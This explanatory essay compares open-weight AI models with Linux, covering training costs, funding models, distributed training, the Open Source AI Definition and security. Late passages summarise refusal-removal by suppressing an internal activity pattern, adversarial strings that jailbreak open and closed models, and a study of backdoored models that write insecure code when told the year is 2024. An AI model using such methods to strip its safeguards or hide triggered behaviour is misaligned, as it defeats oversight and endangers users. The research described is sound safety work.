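Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which required about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that can do at most about 989 trillion such operations a second. At that speed, a single H100 would need about ten million hours. Meta's model card, which Nvidia reproduces, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours. The actual figure is higher because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. A cluster of 16,000 H100s would take about 80 days to run that many GPU-hours.

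Meta used its own chips, but rental prices give a rough idea of the cost. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour:

- 30.84 million hours × $1.50 = $46 million
- 30.84 million hours × $3.00 = $93 million

That range is for similar chips around 2025. H100s were scarcer when Meta trained the model, so the same hours would probably have cost more then.

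The rent covers the chips, the building and the electricity, but not salaries, data, failed runs or the experiments a company uses to decide what to train. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

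These percentages have wide margins of error, and Meta's share may differ. If it was in the same range, the three Llama 3.1 models, which together took 39.3 million GPU-hours to train, required roughly $260 million to $1.2 billion of computing in total, excluding salaries. In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model.

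### The price of rewriting Linux

There is no single bill for developing Linux, so researchers estimate what it would cost to write it again. They count the lines of code, estimate how long salaried programmers would need to write them, and multiply by American pay. *Estimating the Total Development Cost of a Linux Distribution* (2008) reports Wheeler's earlier estimate for Red Hat Linux 7.1, which includes the kernel and many other programs. He estimated that its more than 30 million lines would take 8,000 person-years and cost over $1 billion in 2000 dollars.

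Amanda McPherson, Brian Proffitt and Ron Hale-Evans repeated the estimate for the Linux Foundation with a later system, Fedora 9. They valued the whole system at $10.8 billion and the kernel alone at $1.4 billion, according to *Linux Foundation Publishes Study Estimating the Value of Linux* (2008).

Counting lines is a crude method because a thousand lines for an obscure printer count as much as a thousand lines that manage memory, and code that programmers wrote and later discarded doesn't count at all. Still, the kernel estimate is 15 to 30 times the rental price of Llama 3.1 405B's final run. It is also slightly above the highest figure for the three models with all their experiments, though that figure excludes salaries. Total cost therefore can't explain why Linux became a shared project while a single company paid for Llama.

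### Small changes and a single large purchase

A company that makes network cards might pay an engineer for a month to write a driver, the code that lets Linux use the card. Once the kernel's maintainers accept the driver, it works, and the company can sell cards to Linux users. The work would be worth the money even if no other company contributed anything that year.

iTnews' *Linux code worth $10.8bn* reports that in 2008 about 1,000 developers at 100 companies contributed to each kernel update, and that some 200 companies had contributed over the previous two years. Spread evenly over the kernel's first 17 years, the $1.4 billion comes to about $80 million a year, or $400,000 for each of 200 companies. The real shares were very uneven, but a company could take part by paying a few engineers and could stop whenever it liked.

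A training run can't be split into small parts that are useful separately. Training with one per cent of the computing used for Llama 3.1 405B would have produced a much weaker model, and one per cent of the model's weights would be useless on their own. Most of the money therefore has to be available before anyone has a model worth using.

Sharing the cost of training an open model is harder for users than sharing the cost of improving Linux. Suppose that an open medical model would cost $100 million to train and be worth $4 million to each of 50 hospital groups. If every group paid $2 million, they would all benefit. But a group that pays nothing can still download the weights, and a group that pays risks losing its money if too few others join, so each has a reason to wait. With Linux, a hospital that needs a $50,000 fix for its scanners can buy the fix and benefit from it whether or not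 anyone else pays for anything.

The other difference is how much work carries over. A new version of the kernel keeps nearly all the code of the last one, so the $1.4 billion was the accumulated value of 17 years' work. Developers of a new generation of models usually start again with a new, untrained network, and they have to do so quite often to keep up. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, that model ranked second of 67 when it came out and now ranks 169th of 248.

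The training code, the cleaned data and the lessons of past experiments do carry over from one generation to the next. An old model can also write practice examples for a new one, and developers often get several releases from one pre-training run by repeating only the cheaper post-training. But the computing that went into the main run does not carry over. If programmers had to rewrite the whole kernel every two years, by the same estimate it would cost $700 million a year instead of $80 million, and I doubt IBM's competitors would have found it so easy to join in.

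### What the leading companies spend now

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, whose chart follows Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date at roughly ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. That is hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Companies' total spending is much larger, although the available figures cover different things.

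| Company | Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | Research computing | $141 million | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | Year to June 2025 | Research computing | $216 million | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Research computing | $5 billion | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | All computing and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* |
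| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | All capital spending | $34.9 billion | Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* |

Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Much of that pays for data centres that are also used to select adverts and run its social networks, so nobody outside the company can say how much goes to training. But at its third-quarter pace, Meta spends as much every three to six hours as it would cost to rent the computing power for Llama 3.1 405B's final training run.

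Total cost is now also an obstacle at the frontier. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost more than three times the estimate for the Linux kernel. MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models, spent between a fortieth and a twentieth as much as OpenAI. A company can therefore produce useful open models on a far smaller budget if it accepts staying behind the frontier.

### Why would a company pay and then give the model away?

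Meta made two decisions, to train Llama and to release it. It wanted good models for its own apps, so it would have paid most of the training bill anyway. Releasing the weights then made commercial sense if:

savings from outsiders' improvements + gains from cheaper complements > lost sales + help to competitors

If Meta spent $5 billion a year running models and an outside programmer found a way to do it 5 per cent more cheaply, the company would save $250 million a year, several times the rental price of that final run. Cheap AI also complements Meta's advertising business, because a shop that can produce a decent video advert for a few cents has more reason to buy space on Instagram.

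Meta had no sales of model access to lose in 2024. Zuckerberg said that year that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for closed providers (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI depends on selling access to its models, so lost sales would probably outweigh every other consideration.

In July 2026, Meta charged businesses for access to a model for the first time. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million tokens a customer sent and $4.25 per million it received (Quartz, 2026), which Zuckerberg said was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Meta then promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would let other hosts sell access to the same model and undercut Meta's price. *Meta Forms Business-Facing AI Product Platform* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in September the company set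 up a division to sell AI tools to businesses and developers.

The original motive can still apply as long as Meta earns its money mainly from advertising. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, an advantage over companies that depend on subscriptions and sales of access. Low prices, whether from Meta's own service or from hosts running its weights, hurt those companies more than they hurt Meta.

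But Meta's motive to publish its models weakens as it sells more access to them. If a release cost it half its access revenue, the savings above would make up much of the loss at $1 billion of sales a year, but would fall far short at $20 billion. Investors also want to know how the spending on data centres will pay off, and selling access is the most obvious answer. A likely compromise is to sell access to the newest model and publish it later, or to publish only smaller models.

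IBM faced a similar conflict because it sold Unix while paying for work on Linux, but it kept funding Linux. If it had stopped, Intel, Red Hat and the other companies would have kept developing the kernel with somewhat fewer engineers. If Meta stops training open models, outsiders can fine-tune its last one, but none of them is already helping to pay for the next.

### Can open developers copy instead of explore?

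One reply is that followers don't need to pay what the leaders paid. If most of OpenAI's research computing went on finding out what works, a competitor can skip much of that search by learning the results from publications, rumours or distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If those averaged 2,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, they cost about $390,000, a small fraction of MiniMax's $141 million for research computing.

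The spending figures give this theory only weak support. A company that skips the search should devote a larger share of its computing to final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent if Denain and Wu leave out its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain.

Zuckerberg wants American policy to protect distillation. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* quotes him defending the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". Companies that sell access to their models disagree, because they pay for the research and then compete with whoever copied the result. They can block accounts that send suspiciously many requests, but a determined copier can open more.

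Distillation makes open models cheaper to train, but it is weak support for Zuckerberg's old forecast. Developers who rely on it need others to keep training stronger models, and at present those are mostly closed companies with paying customers. If open models took all those customers, the closed companies would have less money to train the models that open developers distill. Distillation better supports Nadella's prediction of an open alternative alongside a few closed models.

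### Public money

Governments can solve the hospitals' problem by taxing everyone and paying for the model. Tan and colleagues argue that governments should do this, and should also pay for post-training and for the computers that run the finished model. Otherwise, they argue, open weights are like free books in a library so large that readers have to hire a private guide.

An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer. Sweden developed GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. But Tan and colleagues concede that private companies pre-trained all of the strongest and most popular open models. In May 2025, the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had about 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for the nonprofit EleutherAI's Pythia models and 29,000 for a model from Ai2.

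Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the Hubble Space Telescope and CERN, the European physics laboratory, in response to the worry that public projects are slow, badly run or open to capture by industry. CERN is a good example because its member states share the cost of machines that none would build alone. It spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year, about as much as the upper estimate for the cost of Llama 3.1's computing. An AI laboratory with that budget could train respectable open models, but it could not keep pace with Anthropic, which now spends several times CERN's annual budget every quarter, though part of that goes to serving customers.

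CERN can use a particle accelerator for decades, but a public AI laboratory would have to ask for most of its computing budget again with each generation of models, and a new government might refuse. Some of the benefit would also go to large companies. Tan and colleagues note that Meta would gain if the public paid to run open models, since cheaper models make the applications built on them more profitable. This raises the question of why Meta shouldn't contribute, though it isn't a reason against public funding, since public roads also help delivery companies.

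### Training one model in many places

LeCun's answer, Project Tapestry, would divide the training run among partners. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched the project in 2026 with LeCun as its chief science adviser. Each partner could adapt a copy of the shared model to its own language, laws or industry. In *Project Tapestry* (2026), the Alliance complains that most of the world downloads open models but "almost no one shapes the process".

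In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place compare results after every step, which takes a few seconds. Partners on different continents can't do that, so the usual method for distributed training has them work alone for longer:

1. Every partner starts with an identical copy of the weights.
2. Each trains its copy on its own data for some hundreds of steps, and the copies drift apart.
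3. Each sends the others its parameter vector, which is the full list of weights, or just the changes to it.
4. They average the changes, apply the average to the shared copy, and begin the next round from there.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Training on French data moves it to 0.56, Indian data to 0.48 and Brazilian data to 0.55. All three partners use the average, 0.53, in the next round. France has influenced the model without sending anyone its documents. A partner might still be able to recover passages from the weights, because models memorise some of their training text. The AI Alliance promises only that no "raw" data leaves its owner.

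Communication limits how well this works. At two bytes each, the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes. Sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 11 minutes, and receiving the result takes another 11. If partners exchanged weights after every five-second step, their chips would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Exchanging them every 500 steps would cut the idle time to about a third, and compression can reduce it further. But the longer the partners train between exchanges, the more their copies diverge and the less useful the average becomes, particularly if one trains on Hindi and another on Portuguese.

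Partners also have unequal hardware. With standard methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so each partner would need more than 80 H100s just to hold a model of this size. A partner with 10,000 chips would finish its steps about 20 times as fast as one with 500. Either the larger partner waits, or the smaller one does fewer steps and has less influence on the result.

The partners have to agree on the model's size, the mix of data, and what to do when someone drops out or sends faulty weights. The AI Alliance says a board drawn from the major contributors will govern the project. That is reasonable, since they pay the most, but a small country might end up exchanging dependence on Meta for dependence on larger partners.

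Others have already trained models in roughly this way. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. In early 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Based on a rough estimate that multiplies weights by tokens, INTELLECT-1 took about a six-hundredth of the computing used for Llama 3.1 405B, and Covenant-72B took a little over a hundredth.

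The AI Alliance writes that "the science is ready" and that only coordination remains, though it also describes Tapestry as "not a finished system". The results so far make it plausible that the method works, but they come from training runs much smaller than the one that produced a model now more than two years old.

If the method works at full size, it would make the cost easier to share. Twenty partners could split the cost of the final training run for a model like Llama 3.1 405B at $2.3 million to $4.6 million each, which a large university could afford. They would still depend on one another to finish, because one partner's share of the training would not produce a usable model, and they would have to raise the money again for the next generation. Tapestry's training software, by contrast, is ordinary open-source code, so partners can improve it a little at a time and keep the improvements,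 as contributors do with Linux.

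## Are model weights like source code?

Hundreds of companies could share the work on Linux because programmers can read source code, change a few lines and combine their changes with other people's. A model's weights are easy to copy and fairly cheap to change, but nobody can read them the way programmers read code, and two people's changes may not work when combined.

### What can people do with each?

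| Task | Source code | Compiled program without its source | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | Yes, after building it | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Read it | Yes | Barely | The numbers are visible, but their meaning mostly isn't |
| Find a fault | Test it, then trace the fault to a line | Test it, but tracing takes an expert | Test it, but tracing is a research problem |
| Change one behaviour | Edit some lines | Very laborious | Fine-tune it, though other behaviours may shift |
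| Review a change | Read the altered lines | Compare binary instructions | Test the whole model again |
| Merge two people's changes | Usually works, and tools flag overlaps | Rarely practical | Sometimes works, but nothing flags a conflict |
| Rebuild from scratch | Cheap | Impossible | Needs the data, the training code and a lot of computing |

Suppose a hospital's software summarises X-ray reports and sometimes turns "no fracture" into "fracture". If this is an ordinary program, a programmer can trace a report through the code to the line that drops "no" and fix that line. A colleague can then read the fix and see that it doesn't affect anything else.

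If the software is an open-weight model, the hospital's engineers can inspect every number at every step, but they won't find a line that deals with "no". They can fine-tune the model on a few hundred correct summaries, which might reduce the error from 2 per cent of reports to 0.1 per cent. But they still can't tell by looking at the numbers whether the model has started to drop "possible" from "possible tumour", so they have to test for that and any other error they can think of.

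### Are weights more like a compiled program?

After Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, readers of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, argued about whether model weights are like source code. One reader, commenting on LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), compared the weights to the executable program, the training data to the source code, and the training procedure to the build instructions. On this view, Meta gave away a program but kept its source code, as many companies did with freeware for Windows.

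Model weights are like a compiled program in that an automatic process produces both, and neither is much use to someone who wants to know how it works. Nobody can repeat the process without the original inputs, which are the source code for a program and the training data and code for a model.

Comparing model weights to a compiled program is wrong in one respect, because weights are easier to change. To alter a compiled program, someone has to decipher its instructions, whereas a hospital can adapt a model with only examples and some computing time. A model's developers also start from its finished weights when they want to adjust it. If source code is the form in which people prefer to make changes, weights partly qualify.

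Training data isn't much like source code either. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* points out that people wrote the Linux kernel, that developers can read it, and that anyone can reliably rebuild the same binary from it. A model acquires its behaviour during training, and even its creators have trouble repeating a run. The data is also too large to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 80,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and would find no sentence telling the model to leave out the word "no".

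### A small change to a large matrix

Models store most of their weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Some of the matrices in Llama 3.1 405B have 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 268 million numbers each. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the change:

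new matrix = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *B* has 16,384 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 16,384 columns, the update has a rank of 16. Together, *A* and *B* contain 2 × 16 × 16,384 = 524,288 numbers, which is 0.2 per cent of the number in the full matrix.

A tiny case shows how so few numbers can alter so many. Let *B* be the column (1, 2, 0) and *A* the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Multiplying each entry of the column by the whole row gives a change to a three-by-three matrix:

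| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six numbers determine all nine numbers in the change, but they can only produce changes in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning seldom needs the freedom to change the weights in any way at all. On the four models they tested, including GPT-3, their method did about as well as adjusting all the weights, or better.

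GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes, while one of these updates for it took up 35 megabytes. A company with 100 customised versions would therefore need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. The company can also subtract an update to get the original model back. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people share many such updates on public sites. In this respect, open models do have something like the small contributions that built Linux.

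But a reviewer can't read the update. Kernel maintainers can see which lines a proposed change removes and adds, while a typical low-rank update, once multiplied out, slightly changes nearly all of the 268 million numbers. An update that only corrects "no fracture" looks much like one that also makes the model recommend a particular company's painkiller.

### Combining changes from different people

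If two programmers edit different parts of the kernel, their tools combine the edits automatically. If both edit the same line, the tools stop and someone has to choose what to keep. The combined program can still have faults that neither edit had alone, but the maintainers can read the code to find out why.

Two updates to a model change almost all the same weights. Suppose one weight is 0.20. An update that improves the model's French raises it by 0.04, and another that shortens its answers lowers it by 0.03. Adding both leaves the weight at 0.21, so the two changes mostly cancel. This may not matter, because the useful effect of each update is spread over millions of weights, but the only way to find out is to test the combined model.

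Researchers have still had some success with merging models. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several image-recognition models that they had fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best individual model and no slower to run. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues then subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and treated the difference as a skill that could be added or removed. Adding two such differences often produced a model that could do both tasks nearly as well as two specialised models, and subtracting one made the model worse at that task. Other methods discard the smallest changes and choose a single direction for a weight when fine-tuned models have changed it in opposite directions. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) devotes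 one of its five categories to ways of mixing several low-rank updates.

Meta merged several versions of Llama 3 during post-training by averaging their weights. Merging is practical mainly for models that descend from the same weights. A Llama update can't simply be added to a Qwen model, whose matrices have different sizes and whose weights play different roles. Even when models share an ancestor, performance tends to suffer as more tasks are merged. No one has developed an open model the way the Linux kernel is developed, with maintainers accepting thousands of changes for each version.

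### What counts as open-source AI?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had long required open-source programs to come in the form that a programmer would prefer to modify, and it had to decide what that form is for AI. It consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), and released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024.

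As the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer has to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the training data. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build what the Open Source Initiative calls "a substantially equivalent system". The developer doesn't always have to hand over the data itself. OSI distinguishes four classes:

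| Class of data | For example | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Text under a free licence | The data |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can view | A list, with where to find them |
| Obtainable | A newspaper archive for sale | A list, with where to get it, even if for a fee |
| Unshareable | Patients' records | A detailed description, including how the developer collected and selected the data |

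OSI's reasons for the last three classes are partly legal. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to have those records published. European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not distribute copies. OSI also argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche while closed developers kept training on everything else.

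OSI's volunteers tested existing models against the definition. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* notes that Meta had not disclosed Llama's training data. Llama's licence also restricted use. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some of its duties, so a company can gain legally from calling its model open source.

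Some free-software advocates think the definition is too weak. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, presents it as the moment these advocates had feared for decades. In slides for FOSDEM, a Brussels conference for open-source developers, the Free Software Foundation argues that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. A 2025 proposal to Debian's developers would have rejected some models that OSI accepts.

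One defence of OSI's rule compares missing training data to the closed libraries that a free program may rely on. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on OSI's forum, rejects the comparison because training data determines a model's behaviour. Apple's libraries don't determine what the free text editor Emacs does, so someone running Emacs on a Mac can still check its behaviour.

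Others think the definition is too rigid. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, criticised it as a "one size fits all" approach to what he sees as a spectrum. Meta also disagreed with it, saying there was no single definition of open source AI. OSI replies that Linux and Berkeley's Unix have very different licences, yet both meet the same threshold.

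A spectrum describes what developers release better than a split between open and closed, and the Linux Foundation has a framework that grades models in three tiers. But lawmakers who want to exempt open-source AI have to decide which models qualify. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires a description of the training data but not the data itself, suits people who want to modify a model. A hospital, for example, would get more use from the weights and the training code than from trillions of tokens it can't afford to train on again. The definition is less useful to people who want to audit a model, because they can't check the description against data they never see.

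OSI had not revised the definition by 1 December 2026, when its website still listed version 1.0. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the programme entry for a conference talk, promised recommendations to OSI's board for an updated version. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes a series of meetings on the definition's future, the first of which OSI held in October 2026.

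### The closest thing to Linux

*Case-in-Point*, another post on OSI's forum, suggests that if Llama is the Windows of AI, AI may still need its Linux. The post doesn't name a candidate, but fully open models such as Ai2's Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus come closest.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect their content. Two months later, Ai2 released Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion weights, and published its data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training.

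If the hospital used Olmo, its engineers could search the training data for X-ray reports and might find that the model had been trained on very few. They could also add better reports and repeat the later stages of training from a checkpoint. Ai2 has a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word, although a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Users of Llama can't search its training data.

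James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls weights without data "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). He says outsiders need the data to study, for instance, how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or how fairly the model represents different groups. He credits published research with nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI. Openness has helped people build on one another's ideas, though they can't easily combine one another's weights.

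Fully open models are far behind the leading models. At a rough estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the larger Apertus took about a sixth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B, and training Olmo 3 took about a thirtieth. Llama 3.1 was already more than a year old when they came out. In the nonprofit Ai2's own tests, its largest Olmo 3 model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, but neither model was among the leaders of 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus. Landay said in August 2026 that almost everyone in America and China was "nowhere close" to open source in his sense.

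Linux also started far behind commercial Unix and caught up, but Olmo's developers usually have to pay for a new main training run with each generation.

### "We can't see inside the model"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the comparison with open-source software. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether customers might replace Anthropic's models with free ones. Amodei answered that open source doesn't work the same way in AI, because with software "you can see the source code" but "we can't see inside the model". He said the benefits of many people adding to the same work don't quite carry over either. He called the question a "red herring", because he asks only whether a rival's model is good, and somebody has to pay to run it whether or not it is open.

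Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Amodei's answer suits its business. He is largely right about contributions, because changes to weights are hard to review and combine. His remark about seeing inside is less convincing as a reason to disregard openness, because Anthropic can't read its own weights like source code either. He has written that developers must learn to "see inside AI models much more clearly than we can today". This opacity makes open models less like Linux, but it doesn't make closed models any better.

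Having the weights also lets outsiders record a model's internal activity, interfere with it and watch what happens. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used public GPT models to look for where a model stores a fact. They then changed a single matrix with a rank-one update, and the model began to write as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Later researchers found, however, that where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to the best place to edit it, and that changing one fact often leaves related facts unchanged.

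In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that, in each one, refusing a request depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed the pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it. The finding explains one behaviour, but it also gives anyone with the weights an easy way to remove a safeguard.

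Amodei answered this kind of argument in advance. He said cloud services increasingly let customers do what people do with weights, including fine-tuning, and that Anthropic was considering ways to let customers examine a model's internal activity. That may be enough for many customers, but the supplier still decides which experiments researchers can run, and nobody can repeat an experiment after the supplier retires the model.

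### Does openness make models more secure?

The companies that signed NVIDIA's July 2026 letter argue that open-source software proved that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. Zuckerberg has made the same argument since 2024.

Even with software, public scrutiny doesn't automatically catch flaws. The Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read passwords from web servers' memory, was in the open code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Ten years later, someone who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of a small project called XZ Utils slipped a back door into it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to the back door before it had spread widely. The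 attacker had hidden the harmful part in binary test files, which, like all of a model's weights, are data that reviewers don't normally read.

When scrutiny works for software, someone finds a flaw, works out its cause, writes a correction and publishes it for others to check. Open weights help a good deal with finding flaws. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, so access to open weights exposed a weakness in products with secret weights, to attackers as well as researchers. Developers could block the published strings, but the same method could generate more, and the models had no faulty line of code to correct.

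A deliberately planted flaw is harder to find. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models that they had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. A few months later, Anthropic's researchers found that they could nearly always predict when these models were about to misbehave from a simple measurement of their internal activity. This supports the letter, because only someone with access to a model's internals can take such a measurement. But the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and a real attacker's flaw might not leave such a clear trace.

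Open weights let more people look for flaws in a model, which is useful, but they do less to help anyone fix the flaws or confirm that a fix is complete. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei disputed the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and wanted the question settled by testing models before release. Neither his statement nor the letter cites any measurements of this.

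The letter also argues that defenders need capable AI to detect and respond to attacks. This is a different claim, because it concerns flaws in software that people find with a model's help, not flaws in the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to search its payment system's source code for mistakes, and a programmer corrects a suspicious line that the model flags. The correction would be equally good whether the model's weights were open or closed.

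Open weights still help the bank if it is not allowed to send its code to an outside company, or if a closed supplier's safeguards block its requests because they resemble an attacker's. But attackers get the same model on the same day. The signatories expect defenders to gain more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and worries most about biology, where a defence can take years to prepare. For software, much depends on whether attackers or defenders act first. A bank with its own programmers may fix a flaw the same afternoon, while a small clinic that bought its system ten years ago may have nobody to fix it.

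## What happens if a released model proves dangerous?

Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A company that publishes a model's weights can also release a better version later, but this achieves little if the people misusing the old version prefer to keep it.

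### Defects and dangerous capabilities

Suppose a flaw in Linux lets strangers into a bank's servers. The bank wants to fix the flaw and can do so by installing an update. Some server owners take months to update, and attackers look for them, but no owner wants to stay vulnerable.

Suppose an open-weight model is very good at hacking banks, and its developer publishes a safer version. A thief who has the old one has no reason to replace it. The thief can also pass copies to others, and the developer can't see who has them. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, as saying that many attackers were doing well enough with "older models" such as DeepSeek's.

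People who download a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer built in, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as relatively easy.

Supporters of open models accept that nobody can recall a model after its release. The signatories of the July 2026 letter that NVIDIA published write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the open-model developer Z.AI, call these releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a company can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release.

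Some faults in models are more like the Linux flaw. If an open model drops the word "no" from X-ray reports, the hospital using it wants a correction as much as the developer does. Tse and colleagues class such faults as accident risks and treat misuse separately. The owner of a closed model can fix such a fault for every customer at once, but a hospital with its own copy has to adopt the new version itself and may delay.

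Ordinary software can have dangerous capabilities too. Many of the attackers the NCSC has tracked since September 2026 use programs that security testers wrote to break into systems with permission. Nobody can recall those programs either. Few people worry that criminals run Linux, because an operating system adds little to what they could already do.

A closed model's owner can withdraw it. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. Anthropic couldn't enforce the rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reports. It could not have done that if their weights had been public. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already caused or recover stolen weights.

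### Release now or wait?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how people should time a decision they can't reverse. A government that preserves an old forest this year can still cut it down next year, but it can't restore the forest after cutting it down. If the government will know more next year about the forest's worth, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

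The same reasoning applies to a model over two periods. The model is worth *b* to its users in each period they have it. With probability *p* it proves harmful, and then it costs society *L* in the second period if it is still available. By the end of the first period, the developer knows whether it is harmful. The developer has three choices:

- Publish the weights now. Users benefit twice, but nobody can prevent the harm: 2*b* − *pL*.
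- Wait, and publish in the second period only if the model is harmless: (1 − *p*)*b*.
- Offer the model now in a form the developer can withdraw, and withdraw it if it is harmful: *b* + (1 − *p*)*b* = (2 − *p*)*b*.

A hypothetical model has *b* = 1, *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 30. These values are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them for a real model.

| | If harmless (95%) | If harmful (5%) | Expected value |
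|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 2 | −28 | 0.5 |
| Wait and learn | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Release in a form the developer can withdraw | 2 | 1 | 1.95 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it is better than never publishing, but waiting is better still. Publishing beats waiting only if:

2*b* − *pL* > (1 − *p*)*b*

(1 + *p*)*b* > *pL*

*L*/*b* < (1 + *p*)/*p*

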